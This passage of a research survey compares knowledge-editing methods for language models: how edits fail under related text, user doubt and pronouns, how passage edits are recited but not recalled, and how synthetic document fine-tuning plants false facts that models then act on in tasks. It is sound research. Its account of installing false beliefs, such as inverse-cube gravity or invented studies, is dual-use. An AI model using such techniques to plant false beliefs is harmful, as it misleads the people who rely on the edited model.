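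The first answer would pass an efficacy test and the second would pass a locality test. The two answers are compatible, since a biologist could write a horror novel, but the second brings in the model's other information about Dawkins, little of which fits *Misery*. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that every edited fact has a neighbour like this, an unedited fact whose related questions overlap with its own. A user who asks several questions about the subject will tend to run into it.

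The edited model went back to its old answer even though its earlier, edited answer was still in its input. When the researchers tried the same conversation on the unedited model, it stuck with King despite the user's doubts. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that the model doesn't drop every answer that a user questions. In another of their examples, the edit correctly updated an outdated fact, and the model again returned to the old answer after several turns.

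### Separating the format from the conversation

To test on a larger scale, Ma and colleagues replaced the live conversation with fixed prompts and ran them on 2,000 CounterFact records, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. The model writes freely, and an edit counts as successful if the new answer appears in the first sentence.

One record changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The direct prompt is the unfinished sentence "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". To make what the paper calls a cloze, another language model expanded this prompt into a longer sentence with the gap in the middle. For the simulated dialogue, a language model wrote three to five exchanges based on the subject's Wikipedia article. In the dictionary example, neither speaker mentions Persian, though one mentions the University of Tehran Press.

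| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | In-context editing (IKE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Rewritten cloze | 66.7% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| Wikipedia passage, then direct prompt | 55.7% | 81.2% | 93.2% |
| Simulated dialogue, then direct prompt | 56.7% | 81.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulated dialogue, then rewritten cloze | 33.2% | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| Simulated dialogue, then direct prompt with a pronoun | 27.1% | 44.7% | 89.5% |
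| User raises doubts | 16.9% | 24.2% | 1.3% |

The new format and the dialogue together lower ROME from 99.9% to 33.2%. The format alone lowers it by 33 points and the dialogue alone by 43. MEMIT loses more from the format (27 points) than from the dialogue (18). In-context editing loses only 2 points from the format and 6 from the dialogue, but 20 from both together, so a method that seems to withstand each change may still be vulnerable to the combination.

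The dialogue layout itself made almost no difference when the text came before a direct prompt. A plain Wikipedia passage lowered scores by the same amount, to within a point, for all three methods. Related text weakens the edit regardless of who is supposed to have written it. The simulated dialogue also never contains an answer from the edited model, so these scores don't measure how the edit holds up after the model has stated the new fact.

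The rewritten cloze changes more than the format. The rewriting model had the original answer in its input when it expanded the sentence, so the words around the gap may suit "Persian" better than "Russian". The prompt also adds a question-and-answer layout and a worked example about a guitarist.

Pronouns also cause edits to fail, and they are a more natural problem because people in conversation seldom repeat a full name. When the last line after the dialogue read "The language of it is", ROME's success rate dropped from 56.7% to 27.1% and MEMIT's from 81.6% to 44.7%. This is probably because both methods tie the new fact to the model's internal representation of the subject's name. In-context editing, which does not, lost only 4 points. In a smaller experiment on 1,000 records, Ma and colleagues had the edited model replace the pronoun with the name before answering. With a Wikipedia passage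 before the prompt, this raised ROME's score from 21.0% to 36.8%.

In many of these failures, the edited model gave neither the new answer nor the original one. After the simulated dialogue and the direct prompt, the model edited with ROME gave the original answer in 20.0% of cases, so it gave neither answer in at least 23%. On zsRE, the same test cut ROME's success from 95.9% to 15.1%, but the original answer appeared only 0.8% of the time. Many of the original answers may have been weak in the model before editing, since the unedited model completed only 31.8% of the direct CounterFact prompts with the original answer, and 57.0% when the prompt included examples. Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses the original answers without erasing them. This is plausible where the original answer came back, but it doesn't explain the other failures.

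True updates may survive related text better than false ones. The researchers also edited GPT-J, an older model, with facts that had changed between 2021 and 2023. After a related passage, ROME succeeded on 84.4% of these and MEMIT on 80.2%. ROME's success rate fell by 16 points, compared with 44 on CounterFact's false edits, but MEMIT's fell by about the same amount in both cases. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models.

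### One sentence before the question

A year later, Park and colleagues tested the effect of added context while keeping the format the same. The edited model completes the same sentence twice, once alone and once after another sentence of at most 20 words. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the added sentence might be about FIBA, the international basketball federation.

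After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 90.9% without the extra sentence and 72.7% when the sentence contained a word linked to the original answer, such as "FIBA" for basketball. It fell to 46.4% when the sentence contained the original answer itself. Part of that drop may come from the test's ban on the old answer in the model's output, because a model is likely to keep writing about basketball after a sentence that mentions it.

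The linked word alone was about as harmful as a full sentence containing it (73.2%), so the grammar of the added text hardly matters. But when the added sentence contained the new answer, success rose to 93.6%. If an edited model has already answered "Rome", that answer may well support the edit at the next question, as long as nothing in between brings up Paris.

Park and colleagues then moved the added sentence into a user's message and let the model finish the edited statement as its reply. With a shorter output limit of 10 tokens, MEMIT's success after sentences linked to the old answer fell from 86.5% to 73.9%. They speculate that training to please users makes models attend too much to what a user has written. But the move also adds the chat format, which alone disrupted some edits in earlier tests. Their control with unrelated sentences suggests how much the format contributes, since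 the same move lowered success there by 5 points, from 92.4% to 87.4%. The other 7 or 8 points of the roughly 13-point drop would then come from the content of the user's sentence.

CoRE, a method from the same paper, partly fixes this weakness. It computes each edit after a range of distracting openings and penalises differences between the model's internal states across them. CoRE raised the success rate from 72.7% to 83.1% after sentences linked to the old answer, but reached only 55.4% after sentences that contained the old answer.

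### When the user objects

The last row of the table above has the lowest scores and is the hardest to interpret. Ma and colleagues used two prompts to raise doubts, both of which begin with the model's new answer already written out. In the first, the user says that this can't be right and that the correct answer is clearly something else, then tells the model to rethink. In the second, the user states the original answer and asks for confirmation. This prompt also includes a pre-written reply in which the model agrees and apologises for the confusion, followed by another request for the answer.

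By that point the text already contains a concession written for the model, so a model that simply continues the text consistently will give the original answer. A model can fail the first prompt for a different reason, just by following its instructions. The paper reports one score for both prompts, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from social pressure, the old answer appearing in the text, or the scripted apology.

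In-context editing, which held up best of the three methods under every other change to the prompt, falls to 1.3% here. Its new fact appears only in the prompt, and the objection contradicts it later in the same prompt. The weight edits do only a little better. The experiment did not test the same prompts on facts that the unedited model knows well. If the model's answers changed as often on those facts, the low scores would mostly reflect how compliant Llama-2-7B-chat is.

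An edit can survive related text and still fail when someone doubts the model's answer. In a test on 1,000 CounterFact records, the fine-tuning method FT-M kept 90.6% of its edits after a Wikipedia passage and 85.7% when the question also used a pronoun, but only 7.1% under doubt. Model size also matters under doubt. ROME scored 44.8% and MEMIT 58.7% on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, more than twice their scores on the smaller model.

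An objection doesn't remove the edit. Ma and colleagues had the edited model state which fact the prompt asks for before answering. In an example from their instructions, a prompt full of doubt is reduced to "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". This extra step raised ROME's score under doubt from 16.9% to 75.5%. The new fact was still available in most cases, and the model produced it once the plain wording came right before the answer. But the same step lowered the score on the rewritten cloze from 67.0% to 41.7%.

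### Dialogue tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly reused the doubt prompts. *SAKE* (2025) introduces a method that edits by steering the model's internal activations, and finds that it withstands both prompts better than ROME and in-context editing do. It also notes that the first prompt is so repetitive that models often just repeat the input. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the same two prompts, including the scripted apology, to measure robustness. Neither test lets the user respond to what the edited model writes.

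*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to a real exchange. It edits what a model reports about the views of public figures, then questions the model over three turns in 200 examples. In one, the edited model is meant to describe Donald Trump as a supporter of an unrestricted right to abortion. The first question asks for his stance. The second asks why the model now says otherwise when he is widely known to have opposed this position, and the third rephrases the challenge. Agreement with the edit fell further with each turn. The paper attributes this to editing with single, friendly questions, which don't prepare the model for a hostile conversation.

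That extends the 2024 result from facts to opinions and shows that a repeated challenge does more damage than a single one. It still doesn't separate the effect of pushing back from the effect of restating the original position, because every challenge does both. A user who merely asked the same question three times might get the new answer each time, but none of these tests includes that case. They also don't repeat the gentler approach through related topics that undid the edit about *Misery*.

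Edits may fail more often in real conversations than in any of these tests, because people talk about well-known things. Ma and colleagues found that subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically get 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia views a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets get about 10,000 to 100,000. Edits to the most-viewed subjects still worked on the direct prompt, but on reworded prompts they scored about 14 points below the average with ROME and 11 below with MEMIT.

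## Reciting an edited passage and answering questions about it

New facts often come several to a text. A report on a company takeover, for example, may name the new owner, the new chief executive and the departments that will close. A developer may want to edit the whole report into a model. Researchers call this unstructured knowledge editing, because the text is not first broken into triples. Users will then ask short questions about single details, whereas in the long-article problem the edit is one fact and the output is long.

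### Installing a passage

MEMIT and related methods make an edit by computing a new internal state for a single token, usually the last one of the subject's name. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly for passages. The new state only has to make "Rome" more probable than its rivals when the answer is one word, but for a passage it has to make a hundred or more words probable in the right order. The passage starts with a very low probability, and the new state has less influence on words further away from it. In the paper's tests, the performance of MEMIT and AlphaEdit dropped sharply when the new text exceeded 30 tokens.

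One of the edits describes John Mayne as a journalist with over a decade of experience who has written for *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. After MEMIT applied this edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that it couldn't find much about his background, then credited him with work for the BBC and *The Guardian*.

UnKE, an earlier method for passages, changes all the weights in one layer instead of a single matrix. AnyEdit instead breaks the passage up and repeats the usual edit for each piece:

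1. Split the passage into chunks, for example of 40 tokens.
2. Give the model the prompt and every chunk before the current one, and take its internal state at the last token of that text.
3. Adjust this state until the current chunk is as probable as possible.
4. After doing this for every chunk, change the weights so that the model produces the adjusted states by itself.

For chunk $Y_k$ and prompt $X$, the adjustment to the state $h_k$ is

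$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta} \; -\log P_{h_k + \delta}(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

Each state now has to make the model generate only 40 tokens. But the method may have a weakness, because under the formula the model learns every chunk after the first as a continuation of the earlier ones, and a user who asks about a fact in the third chunk won't supply the first two.

### Two benchmarks and their scores

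Most tests of passage editing use UnKEBench or AKEW. UnKEBench has 1,000 texts, each with a question that the whole text answers, a rewording of that question, and several sub-questions about single facts. AKEW takes edits from datasets such as CounterFact and MQuAKE and places each new fact in a passage. One of its edits changes Wellington's twin city from Sydney to Sheffield. The passage begins with Sheffield's industrial heritage and its history since the 12th century, and mentions Wellington only in the third sentence.

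The original prompt and the reworded prompt both call for the entire passage, while a sub-question calls for a few words of it. The usual score for all three is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's output and in the reference text, ignoring any words in between. If this series has $L$ words, the reference $m$ and the output $n$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

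A recall close to 100% on a long passage is good evidence that the model can recite it, but high recall on a short answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. One edited model was asked how old Henry Feilden was when he joined his local council. The passage gives 25, but the model replied in a full sentence that he was 35. If the reference were the same sentence with the right number, 12 of its 13 words would match, giving a recall of 92%. Against the same reference, the correct one-word answer "25" would get a recall of 8% and an $F_1$ of 14%.

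Many papers add a semantic score, which compares numerical representations of the two texts. A text can score well while using synonyms, but being on the right topic also raises its score. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 63 on UnKEBench's passages by this measure and 24 on ROUGE-L.

Neither kind of score measures whether the text is true. Jiang and colleagues also built a dataset of long texts, including mathematics, code and poetry. In one item, the problem is to find $\log_y(x^4)$ given that $\log_x(y^3) = 2$, and the target text derives the answer 3/8. The correct answer is 6, because $x^2 = y^3$ and so $x^4 = y^6$. The models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered 6, which counts as a failed edit, and the model edited with AnyEdit reproduced the faulty derivation.

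Some of the "new" facts in the passages were already true before the edit. Sheffield is in South Yorkshire, for example, and a sample item from UnKEBench gives a roughly accurate account of how cone cells detect colour. An unedited model can therefore answer some of the sub-questions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, measured a ROUGE $F_1$ of 36.7 for an unedited Llama-3-8B on AKEW's questions, and their best editing method raised this only to 47.0. UnKEBench leaves more room for improvement, since the unedited model scored 17.5 on it.

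### Perfect recital, missing facts

AnyEdit largely solves the problem of recital. On UnKEBench with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised MEMIT's ROUGE-L from 30.5 to 93.0 on the original prompt and from 28.7 to 85.9 on the reworded one. On the sub-questions, the score rose only from 22.6 to 41.7. Combined with UnKE, AnyEdit reached 99.7 on the original prompt but 41.5 on the sub-questions. (The paper's main table gives 95.6 for AnyEdit on the reworded prompt, but according to a more detailed table this is the semantic score.)

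*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* finds the same gap with other methods, including µKE, which builds on AnyEdit by coordinating the changes for different chunks. It uses an extended version of UnKEBench and adds a "hit rate", the share of single-fact questions whose response contains the complete key phrase. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one passage edited at a time.

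| Method | Passage, original prompt (ROUGE-L) | Passage, reworded prompt (ROUGE-L) | Single facts (ROUGE-L) | Single facts (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100.0 | 96.5 | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 96.6 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| µKE | 97.5 | 90.9 | 25.9 | 19.6 |
| UnKE | 89.7 | 82.1 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

The model edited with FT-M can recite the passage word for word, but gives the key phrase in answer to only about a third of the questions about it. Rewording the request lowers the recitation score by only a few points, so the usual test of generalization doesn't reveal the problem.

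The gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because both single-fact scores depend heavily on exact wording. One response correctly placed Sheffield in the northern region of England, but the paper lists it as an error because the expected answer was South Yorkshire. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model instead of word overlap. With LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, the edited model scored 64.1% when asked for everything in the passage and 46.6% when asked for one fact at a time, a gap of about 18 points rather than 60. The edits were also harder to recite, because the study attached each passage to a vague prompt such as "introduce X" and then tested the model with a different prompt.

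Even the 46.6% includes some answers that few users would want. One passage describes a songwriter, Elvin Penner, who has written hits for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. When asked which artists Penner had written for, the model edited with LoRA recited the passage from its first sentence. Its answer included the names, but also a magazine interview and a Grammy. The model seems to reach the fact by reciting the passage from the beginning rather than recalling it directly.

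All of these near-perfect recitals come from models with a single edited passage. *ManiEdit* tested AnyEdit on Qwen2.5-7B by editing in 500 passages one after another. ROUGE-L on the original prompts was 15.9, compared with the 94.9 that Jiang and colleagues measured for the same model and benchmark with one passage at a time. ManiEdit's own method, designed for long sequences of edits, reached 39.4.

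### Context reliance

Zhou and colleagues trained models on whole passages with ordinary next-word prediction, then asked about the facts in order. Scores were lower for facts that came later in the passage. Between the first and last positions, ROUGE fell by up to 56.0% and the semantic score by up to 38.3%.

They call the cause context reliance. Suppose a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later mentions that he won the 2022 World Cup. Training on the passage makes "World Cup" more probable after all the text that precedes it, including the date of birth. The question "What did Messi win in 2022?" lacks most of that text, so the model may not give the answer. Questions about facts that come later in the passage lack more of the preceding text.

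To test this, they put the preceding part of the passage before the question, making sure it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely, even for facts late in the passage, so the edit had stored something useful that the question alone didn't elicit.

They also prove a small theorem about how this could happen. In a simplified transformer, nearly all attention goes to two earlier tokens, one relevant to the fact ("Messi") and one incidental (the birth date). The model predicts the next word from a blend of the two, and a single training step links the new answer to this blend, not to "Messi" alone. If the incidental token is missing, the blend changes enough that the model reverts to what it associated with the relevant token before the edit. Real edits involve many steps and many layers, so the theorem shows a possible mechanism but doesn't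 establish that it explains the results in Llama or Qwen.

*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* suggests that the model learns late facts too weakly, whereas Zhou and colleagues think it ties them to the wrong cues. Even before any edit, Qwen2.5-7B predicts the later words of a passage better than the earlier ones, because the earlier sentences contain clues. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the sentences, so it doesn't come from later sentences being simpler. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst, so it does little to teach the model a late fact that already looks like a plausible continuation.

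This finding also makes the experiment with restored context less conclusive. Earlier sentences help even an unedited model predict the next words, so some of the recovery would probably have happened without the edit. Running the same test on an unedited model would show how much of the recovery comes from context alone.

Zhou and colleagues tested two obvious remedies, and neither worked. Training on each sentence separately slightly improved recall of later facts but hurt recall of earlier ones, possibly because a lone sentence doesn't make clear who "he" is. Training on several rewritten versions of the passage lowered recall at every position. This is surprising because synthetic document fine-tuning depends on presenting a fact in many different texts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have added noise, or that repeating the same content may have strengthened the dependence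 on context.

### Training with less context

COIN, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps the passage whole but adds two penalties to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{passage}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the passage. The alignment term compares two predictions of each next word, one from the whole preceding text and one from only the last $k$ tokens, and penalizes any difference between them. This would penalize a model that needs Messi's birth date to produce "World Cup". The last term limits changes to how the edited layer processes ordinary text.

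ROUGE fell by 41.8% from the first facts to the last with plain fine-tuning, and by 22.9% with COIN. The paper describes this difference as a 45.2% reduction in context reliance. On UnKEBench with Llama-3-8B, COIN raised the $F_1$ score from 36.0 to 44.5. The abstract reports this relative gain in word overlap as a 23.6% higher editing success rate. UnKE and AnyEdit scored 17.1 and 13.6 on the same questions, no better than the unedited model's 17.5. Jiang and colleagues had reported about 38 and 42 for these methods on UnKEBench's sub-questions, so scores from different papers are not comparable, even with the same model and benchmark.

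COIN closes only part of the gap between reciting an edited passage and answering questions about it. In the October 2026 tests, a simplified version of it on Qwen2.5-7B scored 100.0 for the original prompt and 97.4 for the reworded one, but 36.8 for single facts, with a hit rate of 34.7%. With Liu, Dong and colleagues' version, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.4% of single-fact questions correctly, far more than with the other methods. But its answers to different questions were almost identical, because it kept reciting the passage. They scored 17.4 for diversity, while most other methods scored between 50 and 80.

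FOVEATED, the method from the October 2026 paper, makes the context less dependable in another way. Transformers track the distance between tokens. While the model learns a sentence, FOVEATED randomly shifts the apparent positions of the prompt and of each earlier sentence. The words remain, but the model can't rely on their exact arrangement. Positions return to normal after the edit. Adding FOVEATED to COIN on Qwen2.5-7B raised the hit rate from 34.7% to 47.8%. Across 30 combinations of method, model and dataset, it raised single-fact ROUGE-L every time, by 4.4 points on average.

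One of its control experiments shows that reciting a passage and recalling single facts from it are only loosely connected. When FOVEATED is combined with µKE, the edit first installs each sentence in earlier layers and then the whole passage in later ones. Reversing this order cut the score for reciting the passage from 99.9 to 48.9, while the single-fact score fell only from 29.5 to 29.1.

### Learning from its own answers

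COIN and FOVEATED still train the model on the words of the passage. Liu, Dong and colleagues train it mainly on text the model itself generates. Their method, HPSE, uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher has the passage in its prompt, and its weights stay fixed. The student doesn't have the passage and is trained to respond as if it did. The student generates a response, and at each word the training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. This is called self-distillation because the teacher and student begin as the same model.

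At first, though, the student has not learned the new facts. When asked to introduce Elvin Penner, it may write about something else, and the teacher's corrections to an irrelevant response contain little about Penner. HPSE therefore has the teacher write the next word when the teacher is confident and the student is about to get it wrong. In one experiment, the teacher supplied 26.8% of the words in the first round of training and 1.7% by the third.

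With LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, HPSE raised single-fact accuracy from 46.6% to 58.5% and accuracy on questions that combine several edited facts from 32.0% to 54.7%. The gains with FT-M were smaller, and on Llama-3.1-8B, single-fact accuracy with FT-M fell slightly, from 53.6% to 52.1%.

HPSE also includes some ordinary training on the passage to anchor the new facts. On a subset of UnKEBench, leaving this training out raised single-fact accuracy from 62.5% to 67.1%. This fits with context reliance, since learning to predict the passage word by word seems to interfere with answering questions about it. However, this training did help with combined facts.

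It is less clear that HPSE stops the model from reciting. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute LoRA's low diversity score of 63.2 to reciting, but HPSE scored even lower, at 61.5. In the Penner example, the model trained with HPSE did give the two names in one sentence, but the overall scores don't show how often that happened.

Li and colleagues use self-distillation to edit single facts, with a story in place of the passage. A model is less likely to retract a new fact when its prompt includes a story that explains the change, and their method, CODE, tries to make this effect permanent. The teacher has the story in its prompt and generates explanations that lead to the new answer. The student first trains on the best of these explanations. It then generates its own without the story, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's.

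Across plain questions and questions that offer both answers, the combined retraction rate was between 4.4% and 11.9% with CODE and between 29.4% and 44.7% with AlphaEdit. With extra training data, CODE's rate fell to between 1.8% and 5.8%. Removing the story from both stages raised the rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 5.8% to 54.4%, although accuracy on two-step questions fell only from 75.3% to 62.0%. So on this model, self-distillation alone taught most of the new facts, but the model often retracted them when it had not been given a reason for the change.

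When asked why an answer was correct, models edited with CODE reproduced the intended explanation for 66% to 87% of the successful false edits and for over 91% of the updates based on real changes. Teaching the model about an event that explains the new answer suits a fact that has changed, such as who holds an office. If the model was simply wrong, there was no such event, and inventing one would add a second error.

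### Bringing a document up to date

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) test passage-length input and output together in *DocMEdit*. They compared Wikipedia from November 2023 with Wikipedia a year later and kept article introductions that had gained at least one new person, place or other named entity. The new sentences that mention these entities are the facts to edit into the model. The edited model then receives the old introduction and has to write the new one, adding what has changed and leaving the rest alone. The dataset has 37,990 introductions, with an average of 2.78 new facts each.

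This task combines several difficulties from other formats. The old text is in the prompt, which can make the model revert to the original facts. The request doesn't specify any particular fact, so the model has to identify which ones matter. It also has to copy the unaffected sentences, which makes unwanted changes easy to measure.

The results for Llama 2 include separate scores for named entities in the new facts and in text that should stay the same. Human raters also sorted 100 outputs per method into three levels of coherence. IKE and SKEME search for relevant facts and put them in the prompt, and SKEME uses a graph of connected facts for the search.

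| Method | Names in the new facts | Names in unchanged text | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.5 | 55.4 | 1.05 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.2 | 39.2 | 0.60 |
| MEMIT | 2.5 | 34.9 | 0.62 |
| IKE | 12.2 | 35.8 | 1.03 |
| SKEME | 23.9 | 49.2 | 1.00 |

MEMIT added almost none of the new names, lost many of the old ones and made the text less coherent. Fine-tuning did only slightly better. Even with the facts in the prompt, Llama 2 scored at most 23.9 for new names, so much of the difficulty comes from the task rather than from how the model stores the edit.

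DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, did much better. It scored 55.9 for new names with EREN, a method that keeps the new facts in a notebook and consults it for each request, and 90.2 for names in unchanged text. It scored 27.2 for new names even without an edit, perhaps because its training data included some of the updates. Zeng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 through an online service and tested only methods that don't change its weights, so their results don't show whether a weight edit would work better in a model that can handle the task.

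## Using an edited fact in tasks that do not ask for it

A user who asks a model to update an article tells it which subject matters, but many requests don't. Suppose a developer edits a model's knowledge of baking, changing the temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. Asking the model "At what temperature should I bake a cake?" tests whether it can state the edited fact. Asking it to write software for a smart oven tests whether it relies on that fact, because the program needs a setting for cakes and the user never asks what it should be. A model could answer "450°F" to the question and still write 350 into the program.

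Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the cake example in three tests:

- **Task:** write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a sample baking recipe.
- **Implication:** give advice on temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery's kitchen.
- **Estimate:** work out roughly what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

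### Building a world around the fact

The method that did best in their tests overall is synthetic document fine-tuning. It takes far more work than a locate-and-edit method:

1. **Describe the world.** The researchers start from several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true, with background, reasons and consequences. In the cake world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description settles questions that a bare edit leaves open, such as whether a year would still have the same length under a different law of gravity.
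2. **Write varied documents.** A language model lists types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact.
3. **Add a masked tag.** Every document begins with the same short tag. The training ignores how well the model predicts the tag itself and counts only the text after it.
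4. **Mix in ordinary text.** The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. **Train.** With LoRA, the model learns to predict the next token of all 80,000 texts.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the fact everywhere. One false fact is that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won unanimous support from an advisory committee. A model trained only on documents about Relyvrio may mention it to a user who asks about careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model can learn to raise the subject only when the tag appears. The final models still mentioned their subject somewhat more often than the unedited model did.

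The variety of the training documents matters most when a model has to use an edited fact in a task. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had produced them, starting with texts that only paraphrased the description of the fact. More variety helped a great deal on tests of wider use but made little difference on direct questions. A developer who checked only direct questions wouldn't notice that training on paraphrases had made the edit less useful.

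### Twenty-four false facts

The main experiments install 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts have four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
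| Event after the data ends | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

The events in the last row don't conflict with anything the model has learned, and the unedited model already tended to agree with the false versions, so we can't learn much about editing from high scores there. One item on the published list, the attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened, so some of the list's true and false versions may be swapped.

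Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic document fine-tuning with AlphaEdit and with prompting, a form of in-context editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one.

Facts edited in by prompting or synthetic document fine-tuning carried over to tasks, implications and estimates, while AlphaEdit's edits largely failed on all three. On tasks, the prompted and document-trained models mostly acted on the false fact unless it was egregious. This is more striking for the document-trained models, because their training texts look nothing like a request to write software with a list of tools. The document-trained models' answers also agreed with the false fact in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in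 English.

In one example, the false fact was that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, and that an invented researcher discovered this in 2018. A user asked whether a master's course in finance should require more psychology or more quantitative methods. The document-trained and prompted models both recommended psychology and cited the invented research. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the arguments for each side and didn't mention the research.

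The same three models then estimated the yearly tuition income of courses that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The document-trained model gave $66 million, including $12.7 million of research income that isn't tuition. The prompted model mentioned the invented effect once and gave $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model never mentioned it and gave $23.4 million. A model can therefore bring a false fact into its reasoning without visibly changing its estimate. The judge model looks for specific false claims in the response and doesn't check whether the final number changed, so a high score on estimates shows only that the model mentioned and accepted the false fact.

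### What happens to ambiguous answers

Many responses to such requests fit either version of the fact. Advice on kitchen safety may never mention a temperature. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, could label a response ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues then left it out. If $F$ responses fit the false fact and $T$ fit the true one, the score is

$$\frac{F}{F+T}$$

The judge's instructions for responses that don't mention the false fact differ from test to test. On tasks, the judge should choose "ambiguous" whenever it is in doubt. On estimates, a response that mentions neither 450°F nor 350°F is ambiguous. On implications, a response that doesn't mention the false fact should generally count as agreeing with the true one.

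The scoring rule can make a large difference to an edit's score. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 10 mention 450°F, 5 mention 350°F and 85 mention no temperature. The edit scores 67% (10 out of 15) under the rule for estimates, but 10% (10 out of 100) under the rule for implications. The three tests can't show whether an edit weakens as the request moves further from the fact, because the scoring changes along with the request.

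Leaving out ambiguous responses is reasonable for the smart oven, since the program has to contain some temperature and the test is about which one. But for the maintenance budget, the test should also measure whether the fact comes up at all. Discarding vague responses doesn't explain AlphaEdit's low scores. On tasks and estimates, these responses don't count against the edit, so AlphaEdit's models must have used the true fact in most of the responses that counted.

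### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit changes a single association, such as the one between cake baking temperature and 350°F, but Slocum and colleagues needed it to install a whole description. They split the description into one-clause sentences and had a language model rewrite each sentence as a subject with an old and a new object.

Many of the sentences were poorly suited to AlphaEdit. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and naming it makes the sentence longer. AlphaEdit relies on the internal state at the subject's last token, which reflects everything earlier in the sentence, so a long sentence ties the edit to its particular wording. Slocum and colleagues tried several phrasings and larger numbers of edits but saw no consistent gains.

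The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to install a story, but it doesn't test the use for which AlphaEdit was designed, a single edit from 350°F to 450°F followed by a request for oven software. More effort also went into synthetic document fine-tuning, which used about 20 million tokens of text per fact and a procedure the researchers had refined on the same family of models.

AlphaEdit showed much the same weakness in a different experiment on single facts. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-32B with realistic updates, such as a new chief executive for a company. The model edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered 96.5% of the questions that asked for the new fact directly, but only 4.3% of those that depended on it without asking for it.

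### Training on questions that need the fact

Gao and colleagues blame the usual training material. A model that only ever practises "Who is the CEO of McDonald's?" never has to connect the new name with anything else it knows. Their method makes it do so:

1. A language model writes a background story about the change, for example the appointment of a fictional Robert Sterling as head of McDonald's.
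2. The unedited model lists related facts it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and combines them with the new fact in questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that don't need the new fact.
3. The model learns to answer these questions without the story, through the kind of teacher-student training that HPSE and CODE also use.

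The new element is the choice of questions. These are the results on realistic updates when Qwen3-32B answers without writing out its reasoning:

| Method | Reworded direct questions | Questions that need the new fact | Questions that need two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Teacher-student training on direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
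| Teacher-student training on multi-step questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Plain fine-tuning on direct questions already reached 86.5%, so the multi-step questions add only a few points when the model needs a single new fact. They help more when it has to combine several new facts. Gao and colleagues report that, on a dataset of false edits, their method scored on average 90% higher in relative terms than the best alternative on questions that depend on the edits.

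These test questions are still closer to the edited fact than a request for oven software is, because each has a single right answer that the model can't reach without the new fact. A request for a maintenance budget gets a plausible reply whether or not the model takes baking temperatures into account.

### Challenges and longer reasoning

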